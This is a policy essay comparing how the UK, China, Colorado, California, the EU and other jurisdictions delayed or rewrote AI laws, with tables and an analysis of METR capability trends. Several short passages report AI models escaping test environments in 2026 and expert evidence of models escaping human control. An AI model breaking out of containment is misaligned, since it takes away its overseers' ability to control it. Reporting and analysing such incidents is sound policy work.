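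China's regulators changed their generative AI rules a good deal between the April draft and the final version in July. The draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and, when a model produced forbidden content, to retrain it within three months. No developer could have guaranteed accuracy, since the data came from much of the internet. The final version instead required companies to take effective measures to improve the data's quality and accuracy. The regulators also removed the three-month deadline and the draft's own scale of fines, and exempted research and any service not offered to the public in mainland China. Some of these changes were relief for industry, but the regulators also corrected a requirement that did not fit the technology. They did so by publishing a draft and reading the comments, in far less time than the EU or Canada needed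 for their corrections.

Before launching a chatbot for the general public in China, a company has to pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. The first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other categories include discrimination and the disclosure of personal data. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

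China has added AI to one national statute, the Cybersecurity Law. An amendment in force since January 2026 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The amendment is directed at the government, much as Taiwan's basic act is, and gives companies no new duties on AI.

### The same hiring program in both countries

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications, and an employer runs it privately on the CVs it receives.

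In Britain, the AI Security Institute would not examine a program that screens job applicants, because it tests the most advanced general models. An employer that discriminates breaks the Equality Act 2010, whatever tool it uses. Data protection law requires the employer to assess risks to applicants and gives them the right to contest decisions made by software alone. The 2025 data act relaxed the limits on such decisions but kept that right. Nobody has a general duty to test the program for bias before it goes on sale. Holmes told the Lords that young applicants may not know that AI has rejected them.

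The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has shown how much an existing regulator can do. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The audits were voluntary, though, and vendors that expected bad results had good reason to decline.

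In China the program would probably fall outside all four sets of rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms cover internet information services, such as a public job site, and the generative AI rules do not apply to a tool that an employer uses internally. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does apply, and it requires employers to assess the effect on applicants before using automated decisions and to keep those decisions fair. An applicant can demand an explanation and refuse a significant decision made only by software. As in Britain, these duties fall on the employer, not the vendor. Unlike a chatbot, a program that decides who gets an interview does not have to pass tests, including tests for discrimination, before it goes on sale in China.

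The two countries have almost the same gap, although China has far more AI rules than the United Kingdom. A framework statute would normally fill it, because hiring software is not new, glamorous or visible enough to attract a rule of its own. Recruitment is also missing from Sun's four groups of fields.

### Voluntary access against binding rules

| | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Promised in 2024, absent from the 2026 programme | Planned in 2023 and 2024, absent from the 2025 plan, drafting promised again by June 2026 |
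| Checks before a public chatbot launches | Voluntary, for the most advanced models | Compulsory for services that can shape public opinion |
| What the checks look for | Help with cyberattacks and weapons, loss of human control | Mainly forbidden content |
| Labels on AI-generated material | No general duty | Visible and hidden labels |
| Models still inside the laboratory | Access if the developer agrees | Outside the generative AI rules |
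| Testing of hiring software for bias before sale | No general duty | No general duty |

The British approach's one clear success is that it produced knowledge about the most dangerous abilities of AI models at a time when no legislature could have written a sensible test for them. The institute can also change its methods from one model to the next without asking permission. If the worst risks come from a few models made abroad, a good laboratory with early access may protect the public better than a statute that the companies can avoid. Lord Young, a Conservative opponent of regulation, argued that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos to the institute shows that companies have commercial reasons to care about safety.

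But the scheme includes only companies that already want to take part. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, replied in advance to Young's argument that a more profit-driven company might not hold back a dangerous model. Narayan told developers in October that they should not release a system whose risks they cannot control, but under the present arrangement the government cannot enforce this. Access may also have become a reason not to legislate, because the more the institute depends on early access, the more a government fears any law that might end it. A measure that ministers introduced while they waited therefore now helps to delay legislation. Constantin records Byrne's answer that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

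Defenders of China's approach can argue that it produces rules quickly and that companies have to obey them. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the generative AI rules took effect. Regulators can also correct a mistake in one narrow set of rules, such as those on labelling, without reopening the rules on algorithms, and they showed in 2023 that they will rewrite a draft. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

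China can make these rules quickly because they don't go through the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration writes, interprets and enforces them, and they reflect its priorities. Services that can influence public opinion must register and undergo testing, while software that affects people one at a time, such as in a job application, faces only general law. The rules' own penalties can be small. A company that breaks the main duties on recommendation algorithms risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), unless it has also broken a statute that carries a heavier one. Only a national law could add much larger fines of its own or impose duties on government bodies that the Cyberspace Administration does not control.

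## Colorado postpones a law and California replaces one

Colorado's legislature came close to creating a general duty to test hiring software for bias, which Britain and China both lack, when it passed an act on high-risk AI in May 2024. It postponed the act and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the most capable AI models in September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a milder law exactly a year after the veto.

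### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado AI Act passed in four weeks, between 10 April and 8 May 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an official summary, developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Courts would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise, if it

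- ran a risk management programme,
- completed an impact assessment of the system,
- checked every year that the system was not discriminating,
- told people when AI played a substantial part in a decision about them,
- let them correct wrong data, and
- let them appeal against an adverse decision, to a human if technically feasible.

Developers earned the same presumption by documenting their systems and warning the attorney general within 90 days of learning that one had probably discriminated.

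The bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical text. When Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, Rodriguez had to drop the bill or go ahead alone. Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead. But Polis signed the bill "with reservations", fearing that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The law's duties were to start 21 months later, on 1 February 2026, and Polis wanted legislators to use that time to fine-tune it.

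### Who asked for more time

Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in an open letter to revise the act, and a bill to do so reached the Senate in spring 2025. In 2024 Weiser's office had complained that the act had too few safeguards. A year later Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, asked for a one-year delay unless legislators could fix the act's main problems before the session ended. Weiser argued that

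- Colorado should not move early while other states were still working out solutions,
- AI is hard to separate from ordinary software,
- impact assessments were too costly for many deployers, and start-ups needed an exemption, and
- supervising so many deployers would overwhelm the attorney general's department.

Only the first of these is a reason to wait, while the others are reasons to redraft the law. Weiser already had a new version in mind, in which deployers would begin by disclosing their use of AI and developers would do the testing. Two weeks later CTA (2025), a trade association for consumer technology companies, asked Polis for a delay until 2027.

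The 2025 session ended without a deal. In August Polis called legislators back, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and added the AI act to the agenda. On Sunday night they seemed to have an agreement with consumer advocates and technology companies, but by Monday morning it had fallen through. Denver7's *Colorado's special session comes to dramatic end with collapse of AI deal* (2025) quotes Rodriguez blaming large technology companies, which "don't like the liability". Legislators then cut the bill down to a delay of the law's start date to 30 June 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported votes of 48–14 in the House and 29–3 in the Senate, with nearly all the opposition coming from Democrats who objected to the delay. Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and urged colleagues to vote against it.

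The August postponement gave the parties more time to bargain, and Rodriguez expected them to resume in January. Nobody in the dispute was waiting for AI to settle, though Weiser, who was waiting for other states, came closest.

A working group from the legislature, the governor's office and the attorney general's office tried to break the deadlock, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It delivered a draft in March 2026, but StateScoop reported that legislators still had not introduced a bill by late April, with the session due to end in mid-May. They then passed Senate Bill 26-189 in under three weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change of mood to wider worries about overregulation, which also showed in the Trump administration's campaign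 against state AI laws and the EU's decision to postpone its own obligations for high-risk AI.

### The lawsuit and the federal government

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added to the pressure on 9 April 2026 by asking a federal court to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it would force developers to change their models' output to fit the state's opinions. The Justice Department moved to join the case, objecting that the act required companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Weiser, the defendant, joined both opponents in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. On 27 April a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties and investigation until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's coming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused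 as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The working group had finished its draft before xAI sued, so the suit could not have influenced the draft, though it may have made legislators hurry.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Polis supported the ban, according to CTA, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that created an AI Litigation Task Force, and the administration published a legislative framework in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Colorado case was the federal government's first move against a state AI law under that order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). An executive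 order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court to strike a law down or Congress to override it. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws, so states can still pass them, though they have to expect a federal lawsuit.

### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the category of high-risk AI and instead covers automated decision-making technology, meaning any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The bill applies only when the output materially influences a decision on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

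| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing anti-discrimination law |
| Developers | Document the system, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, report discrimination | Document the system and tell deployers about important updates |
| Deployers | Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Keep records for three years |
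| Before a decision | Tell the person | Tell the person, which a prominent public notice can do |
| After an adverse decision | Correction of data, and human appeal if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to put things right, until 2030 |
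| Discrimination lawsuits | No rule on sharing fault | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer |

Consumer groups have good reason to complain about the changes in the first three rows. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements. Suppose an employer's program shortlists 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a warning sign. Under the 2026 act, each of the 700 rejected women can find out which program ranked her, correct an error in her data and ask for a person to reconsider. None of them can see the other 1,999 results, but the employer can, and the 2024 act gave it a strong reason to check them every year.

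Canada's 2026 privacy bill makes a similar exchange, replacing an earlier text's duties to look for bias with rights for individuals. Colorado's version does help someone who already suspects bias and sues. A developer can share liability if the employer used the program as intended, and neither can use a contract to shift responsibility for its own discrimination. These rules settle, in milder form, the liability question that Rodriguez blamed for the collapse of the 2025 deal.

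The new definition is also an improvement. An employer no longer has to decide whether its ranking software counts as AI, which addresses Weiser's point about ordinary software. The act also exempts chatbots that nobody markets or configures for such decisions, as long as their terms of use forbid using them that way, so the developer of a general-purpose model knows how to stay outside the law. But Weiser had suggested in May 2025 that the state start with disclosure, and legislators could have adopted much of this then.

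### The wait for January 2027

The 2026 act replaces the 2024 text only from 1 January 2027. Read literally, it leaves the 2024 duties in effect from 30 June until then, although the judge's order protected companies while xAI's challenge was pending. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 act "never implemented". In practice, an applicant rejected in December 2026 has to rely on anti-discrimination, consumer and privacy law.

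The attorney general must still adopt rules by the day the duties start, and published a second draft on 6 October. Under that draft, officials presume that a program influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agreed with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this penalises accuracy, because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good program. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Only the employer has that evidence, so it makes sense for the employer to produce it.

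The Chamber also wants at least twelve more months after the final rules, or staged dates. Weiser's department has so far offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind anyone later, and would prefer to have it in the rules. South Korean companies have a clearer promise with a minimum length, but they still want more time.

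Enforcement will be light. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, based on two-fifths of one full-time post. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the department brought and how many companies used the 60 days to correct a violation. That requirement expires with the 60-day rule on 1 January 2030, so legislators can count on two reports.

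The California privacy regulator's own rules on automated decisions take effect the same day. They entitle people to more information and usually require a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. But they cover only larger or data-heavy businesses, and only decisions that software makes without real human involvement. An employer whose recruiter properly reviews each ranking could have duties in Colorado but none in California.

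### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on very large AI models. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold South Korea later chose. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions on which someone had spent $10 million or more. Developers would have had to write safety plans, include a way to shut the model down, and answer to the attorney general if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

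Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill

- singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous,
- ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and so imposed strict standards on basic functions, and
- lacked a basis in an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

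The first objection is a reason to cover more models, and hardly a reason to exempt the largest ones. The second applies better to a law like Colorado's than to this one. The risk of discrimination depends heavily on whether a lender uses AI to decide on loans, but a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window. Wiener told KQED that people were already attempting these harms, and that the bill was about whether AI would make them easier.

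The third objection is an argument for waiting, but Newsom limited it. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that California might well need its own law if Congress did nothing. He also opened the message by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly considering the state's economy too.

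### A year with an assignment

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state work out better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and issued the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June. None of the other governments in this comparison that said they were waiting commissioned a comparable study and published it within nine months.

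The group did not endorse or oppose any bill. It found that the public knew too little about how companies build and test their models, and recommended

- public disclosure of safety practices,
- protection for employees who report dangers,
- evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for the evaluators,
- a system for reporting incidents after release, and
- thresholds that combine computing power with other measures, and that officials can update.

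It also wrote that evidence of models escaping human control, and possibly helping with weapons, had grown even since the March draft. So waiting did produce information about the risks, and that information supported acting.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July, after the report appeared, he expanded the bill to include disclosure duties. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

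| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers | Any size | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Before release | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
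| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing the risks |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, where a breach led to harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Updating | An agency revises the definition of covered models by regulation | A department recommends new definitions every year, and the legislature decides |

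SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that led to harm could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train.

### Which changes the report explains

Disclosure became the core of the law because of the report. It gave Newsom an expert basis for signing requirements to publish safety practices and report incidents, and it probably helped Wiener to add them. Most of these measures were already in SB 1047, which would have required developers to publish a redacted safety plan, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. SB 53 adds a requirement that large developers regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The EU's research exemption may leave much of that internal use uncovered.

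The experts' report does not account for the provisions that were dropped. The experts proposed no general liability rule and did not argue against a duty of reasonable care or a shutdown requirement. They favoured outside evaluation, but legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it. They were also wary of thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model, but SB 53 uses such a threshold for its heaviest duties. Bargaining with the industry more likely caused these changes.

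The year did not resolve Newsom's own objections either. SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them. It leaves out small specialised models, which had worried him, and applies regardless of whether anyone uses a model in a high-risk setting. He had called adaptability critical, but only the legislature can change the threshold under SB 53, whereas the vetoed bill let an agency change it on its own.

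The year's delay did some harm, though probably not much. California had no mandatory incident reports or published safety frameworks throughout 2025, but several large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The bigger loss is the duties in SB 1047 that the replacement law left out. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

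### Evidence first

Newsom and the expert group drew similar conclusions from uncertainty about AI. They thought rules should rest on evidence and that, because companies have most of it, the law should begin by making them disclose it. The group counted simulations, experiments and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. A standard that counted only past harm would rule out any law against a first catastrophe.

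Casper and colleagues also want disclosure first, and list 15 regulatory goals that would help officials find and study risks. They warn against using missing evidence as a reason to do nothing else. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research before regulation, which protected their sales while the harm went on. A very high standard of proof also draws attention to risks that are easy to measure, and away from those that are new, spread thinly or known mainly to the companies themselves. The California experts also used the tobacco industry as a warning, because its companies had known more than they told the public.

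People still disagree about whether legislators should impose duties of care before the disclosures come in. Supporters of waiting can argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards work, so a mandatory one might be useless or harmful. This is a fair objection to requiring a particular test, but a weaker one to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which would have let developers choose their methods and become stricter as knowledge improved. Opponents of that duty objected instead that nobody could say in advance what a court would find reasonable.

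A demand for evidence is easier to trust when the person making it arranges for someone to collect the evidence by a fixed date, as Newsom did. Weiser asked in 2025 for a one-year delay without proposing a study. In October 2026, the Chamber of Commerce asked for twelve more months and a quantitative analysis of what Colorado's rules would cost. Cost estimates are reasonable to want, but EU officials found they could not reliably calculate the cost of their own high-risk duties before the duties applied.

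By this standard, Colorado removed the wrong part of its law. Impact assessments and annual reviews would have shown whether hiring software discriminates, and the attorney general could have learned from them which duties were worth their cost. The legislature could have kept both requirements for large employers and exempted the small ones Weiser was worried about.

California kept the duties that produce evidence, but SB 53 does not name any finding that would bring back the audits or the duty of care. From January 2027, the emergency services office and the attorney general are to publish yearly anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The first recommendations on how to define the models and developers the law covers are due at the same time. The law does not require anyone to assess whether disclosure is enough.

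## What delay gained and cost across the cases

The EU appears twice in the table below because it rewrote a draft and later postponed a finished law.

| Case | Reason given | Main documented cause | Length of delay | Rules in force meanwhile | Main change in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, draft rewritten | None | Work on general-purpose AI, then a dispute over regulating it | 39 months from proposal to law | Data protection law | New duties on AI models |
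| EU, duties postponed | Late standards, guidance and authorities | The same, with competitiveness a likely motive | 16 months for uses such as hiring, 12 for products | Data protection and anti-discrimination law, the Act's bans | Later dates, ban on nudification apps |
| Canada | None (the minister urged speed) | Late consultation, a bundled privacy reform, then prorogation | 30 months, then no law | Privacy, consumer and human rights law, a voluntary code | List of high-impact uses and duties on general-purpose systems, never enacted |
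| Taiwan | Fear of hindering innovation | Slow drafting, a dispute over who takes charge | 29 months | Sector laws, guidelines for civil servants | Lead authority named |
| South Korea | Time for companies to prepare | Industry pressure | At least 12 months without fines | The act, mostly without investigations | Labels and large-model duties added before passage |
| United Kingdom | Risks poorly understood, later the danger of losing access to models | Worry about how Washington and the companies would react | About 29 months from promise to refusal | Existing law, voluntary model tests | No draft published |
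| China | None published | Unknown | Off the plan after 23 months | Four sets of binding rules | No official draft |
| Colorado | Time to repair the act | Dispute over liability and cost | 11 months | Anti-discrimination, consumer and privacy law | Testing duties removed, definition narrowed |
| California | Rules need evidence | The governor's veto, with industry opposition | 12 months | Voluntary safety frameworks | Duty of care replaced by disclosure |

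The delays are measured from different starting points, so their lengths are only roughly comparable. Canada's runs from the introduction of its bill to the bill's death, while Taiwan's starts on the day a minister held back a bill that was not yet public. The EU's 39 months include the time any large European law takes to pass.

The EU's postponement is the only case where unsettled technology came close to being the main cause of delay. In the other cases, the pace of AI was a minor factor, or ministers used it to argue for moving quickly.

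### AI did not settle

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has the most useful measure of how much the technology changed during these delays. It works out how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model in March 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR originally estimated seven months for 2019 to 2025, so progress has sped up.

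If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow eightfold during Colorado's eleven-month delay and more than twentyfold during the EU's sixteen-month delay. Taiwan's delay is over, so the growth during it has been measured. When the science minister held back the basic act in July 2023, GPT-4 could do tasks of about three and a half minutes. A month before the legislature voted, Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of more than five hours, about 90 times as long. The act's definition of AI hardly changed in that time.

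The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so it is not on quite the same scale as the one-hour figure. METR could not keep the old tasks because the newest models were solving nearly all of them. The time people need for long tasks is also uncertain. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the times in the November version are also estimates.

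These problems affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large could lower the 27-hour figure to 12 hours or raise it to 62, but it would shift the older figures in the same direction, leaving the growth much the same.

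The same proportional increase in time horizon can mean a larger or smaller increase in difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. The first part of the growth during Taiwan's wait, from three and a half minutes to about thirty, was therefore easier to achieve than it looks, but this does not apply to the growth from one hour upwards.

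Progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the measured speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For work that models get right 80% of the time, the forecasts were 33 and 41 times too long. These gaps matter to a company deciding whom to employ. They do not help a legislator who was waiting for stability, because a technology that advances quickly in some kinds of work and lags in others is harder to define than one that advances evenly.

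A horizon of 27 hours changes what a law on AI agents or the most capable models has to deal with. It changes very little about a duty to check whether hiring software rejects women more often than men, which is the kind of rule Colorado and the EU postponed.

### Did later texts fit better?

Legislators made some of the changes during the delays in response to new products. Other changes settled disputes over money, liability or ministries, or fixed flaws visible in the first draft.

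| Change | What it answered | Did it need the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| EU adds duties on AI models | New technology (ChatGPT) | Partly, since respondents had described the gap in 2021 |
| Canada adds duties on general-purpose systems | New technology (ChatGPT) | Yes, mostly |
| South Korea adds labels and large-model duties | New technology (generative AI) | Yes, mostly |
| China stops requiring guaranteed accuracy in training data | A fault in the draft | No, only a consultation |
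| EU bans nudification apps | New technology (Grok's images) | Partly, since such apps existed by 2019 |
| Canada lists high-impact uses | A fault in the draft | No |
| Colorado replaces its definition of AI | A fault in the draft | No |
| Colorado removes impact assessments | Politics | No |
| California drops the duty of care | Politics | No |
| Taiwan names a lead authority | Administration | No |
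| South Korea's amendment of December 2025 | Administration | No |

The texts written in response to new technology do fit it better. Canada's second version would clearly have covered ChatGPT, while it was unclear whether the first did. But the legislators in these cases already had an open draft or a law they could amend when the new product appeared. The EU took about a year after ChatGPT's release to learn enough to agree on model rules, and Canada's minister sent equivalent amendments a little sooner. The texts show nothing that legislators learned about AI during the rest of Canada's delay or nearly all of Taiwan's.

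A minister who holds back a bill has no published text to compare with new products. The United Kingdom is the extreme case. It learned more about the most capable models than any other government outside the United States, but it had no published bill to revise with that knowledge.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that a law will cover the next unexpected problem. The EU's amendment came into force in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Legislators had reviewed the Act only weeks earlier and left in place the research exemption that may protect such tests. Waiting another six months would have let them see that problem, but presumably not the ones that will appear in 2027.

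Colorado and California both dropped duties while they waited, but neither state took one out because the technology had made it obsolete.

### Harms during the gap

A harm that happened while a legislature waited can be blamed on the delay only if the delayed law covered it, would have been in force by then, and would probably have changed what the company did. Few of the best-known harms meet all three conditions.

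**Companion chatbots and children.** In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death and his conversations with ChatGPT. Another family sued Character.AI over the 2023 death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. The families allege that the chatbots deepened the children's distress or failed to direct them to help.

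Colorado's 2024 act would not have helped, because the girl died before legislators introduced it and its main duties concerned decisions about jobs, loans and the like. It would have required an ordinary chatbot only to identify itself as AI. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed mass harm from very large models. Canada's amended bill came closest, because it would have made developers of general-purpose systems assess foreseeable harm before release. But the deaths occurred outside Canada, and even if Parliament had passed the bill in December 2023, the government's two-year timetable would have brought it into force at the end of 2025, after all three of them.

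A narrow law dealt with the problem faster. In October 2025 California's governor signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than fifteen months after the Florida lawsuit. The governor had vetoed a general bill on large models a year before signing SB 243, so a state can hold back on one AI law while passing another quickly.

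**Sexual images of real people.** The Grok images of early 2026 also fell largely outside the framework statutes. For deepfakes, South Korea's act and the EU's 2024 Act mainly required labelling, until EU legislators added the ban. Narrow laws addressed the harm directly, such as South Korea's sexual violence law and the British offence of creating such images.

The EU, Canada and Colorado had all written legal duties to address discrimination in hiring, and the British audits of recruitment tools had already found evidence of the risk. In the United States, job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, alleging that its screening tools rejected him for reasons including his race and age. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating.

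If Colorado had kept its original date, employers there would have had to assess AI hiring tools from February 2026. The EU's duties would have started that August. We can't know how many applicants this would have helped, because legislators postponed or removed the assessments that would have supplied the number. As a result, the harm that the delayed laws covered best has the least public evidence.

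**Models that escape during tests.** If Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers would usually have had to report safety incidents sooner than under the law that replaced it. It is uncertain whether the escapes of 2026 would have counted, since no court tested the bill's definitions. The British bill would have made testing agreements binding, but its other effects are hard to judge without a text. A stricter law might well have brought earlier disclosure of the escapes, though perhaps it would not have prevented them.

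Delay has caused less visible harm than one would expect from lists of AI harms, and most of the unseen harm comes from hiring, lending and similar decisions. Advocates of early framework laws weaken their case when they cite chatbot-linked deaths that none of those laws would have covered.

### Law, uncertainty and investment

Governments usually delay to protect investment. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* reports that Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia gave this sort of reason in 2025 for vetoing an AI bill modelled on Colorado's, saying that its rigid framework would burden small firms without large legal departments. Delay may encourage investment by postponing the cost of compliance, but it may also deter investors by leaving them unsure whether a law will come and what it will require.

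Most of the good evidence on the first effect is historical and comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares funding deals from 2014 to 2019 before and after the GDPR, between Europe and the United States, and between industries that depend heavily on personal data and those that do not. Combining these comparisons removes the effects of general changes in the European economy and worldwide changes in data-heavy industries. Funding rounds with American but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. American investors also led fewer of the remaining deals.

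The effect is large and the study's design is strong, but the study does not show that total investment fell by the same amount. It also can't separate the cost of the rules from doubts about how authorities would apply them, because investors in 2018 faced both.

The evidence on uncertainty supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, review the literature for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They find mixed results on regulation itself and more consistent ones on uncertainty, especially for small firms. Their examples include monetary policy and medical devices, where the maker of the first device in a new category spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the firms that follow, and clearer guidance shortens the wait. None of their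 evidence on uncertainty comes from AI law, so the review does not fully support its title. They also summarize GDPR research showing that, across 61 countries, firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost about 8% of their profits, which looks like a cost of compliance rather than of uncertainty.

A study of cryptocurrency rules comes closer to testing the effect of a definite law. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared venture funding for European crypto firms, which came under a new EU regulation, with funding for firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. They estimate that the regulation raised the European firms' quarterly funding by 7–9% relative to the others, and their late-stage funding by 14–17%. Early-stage funding did not change significantly. Investors may have valued a single clear rulebook in an industry with a bad reputation. But crypto firms went through a crash and several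 scandals between 2021 and 2025, which may have affected the European and comparison firms differently. A hiring-software vendor, which can already sell its product legally, may gain less from a licence-like law.

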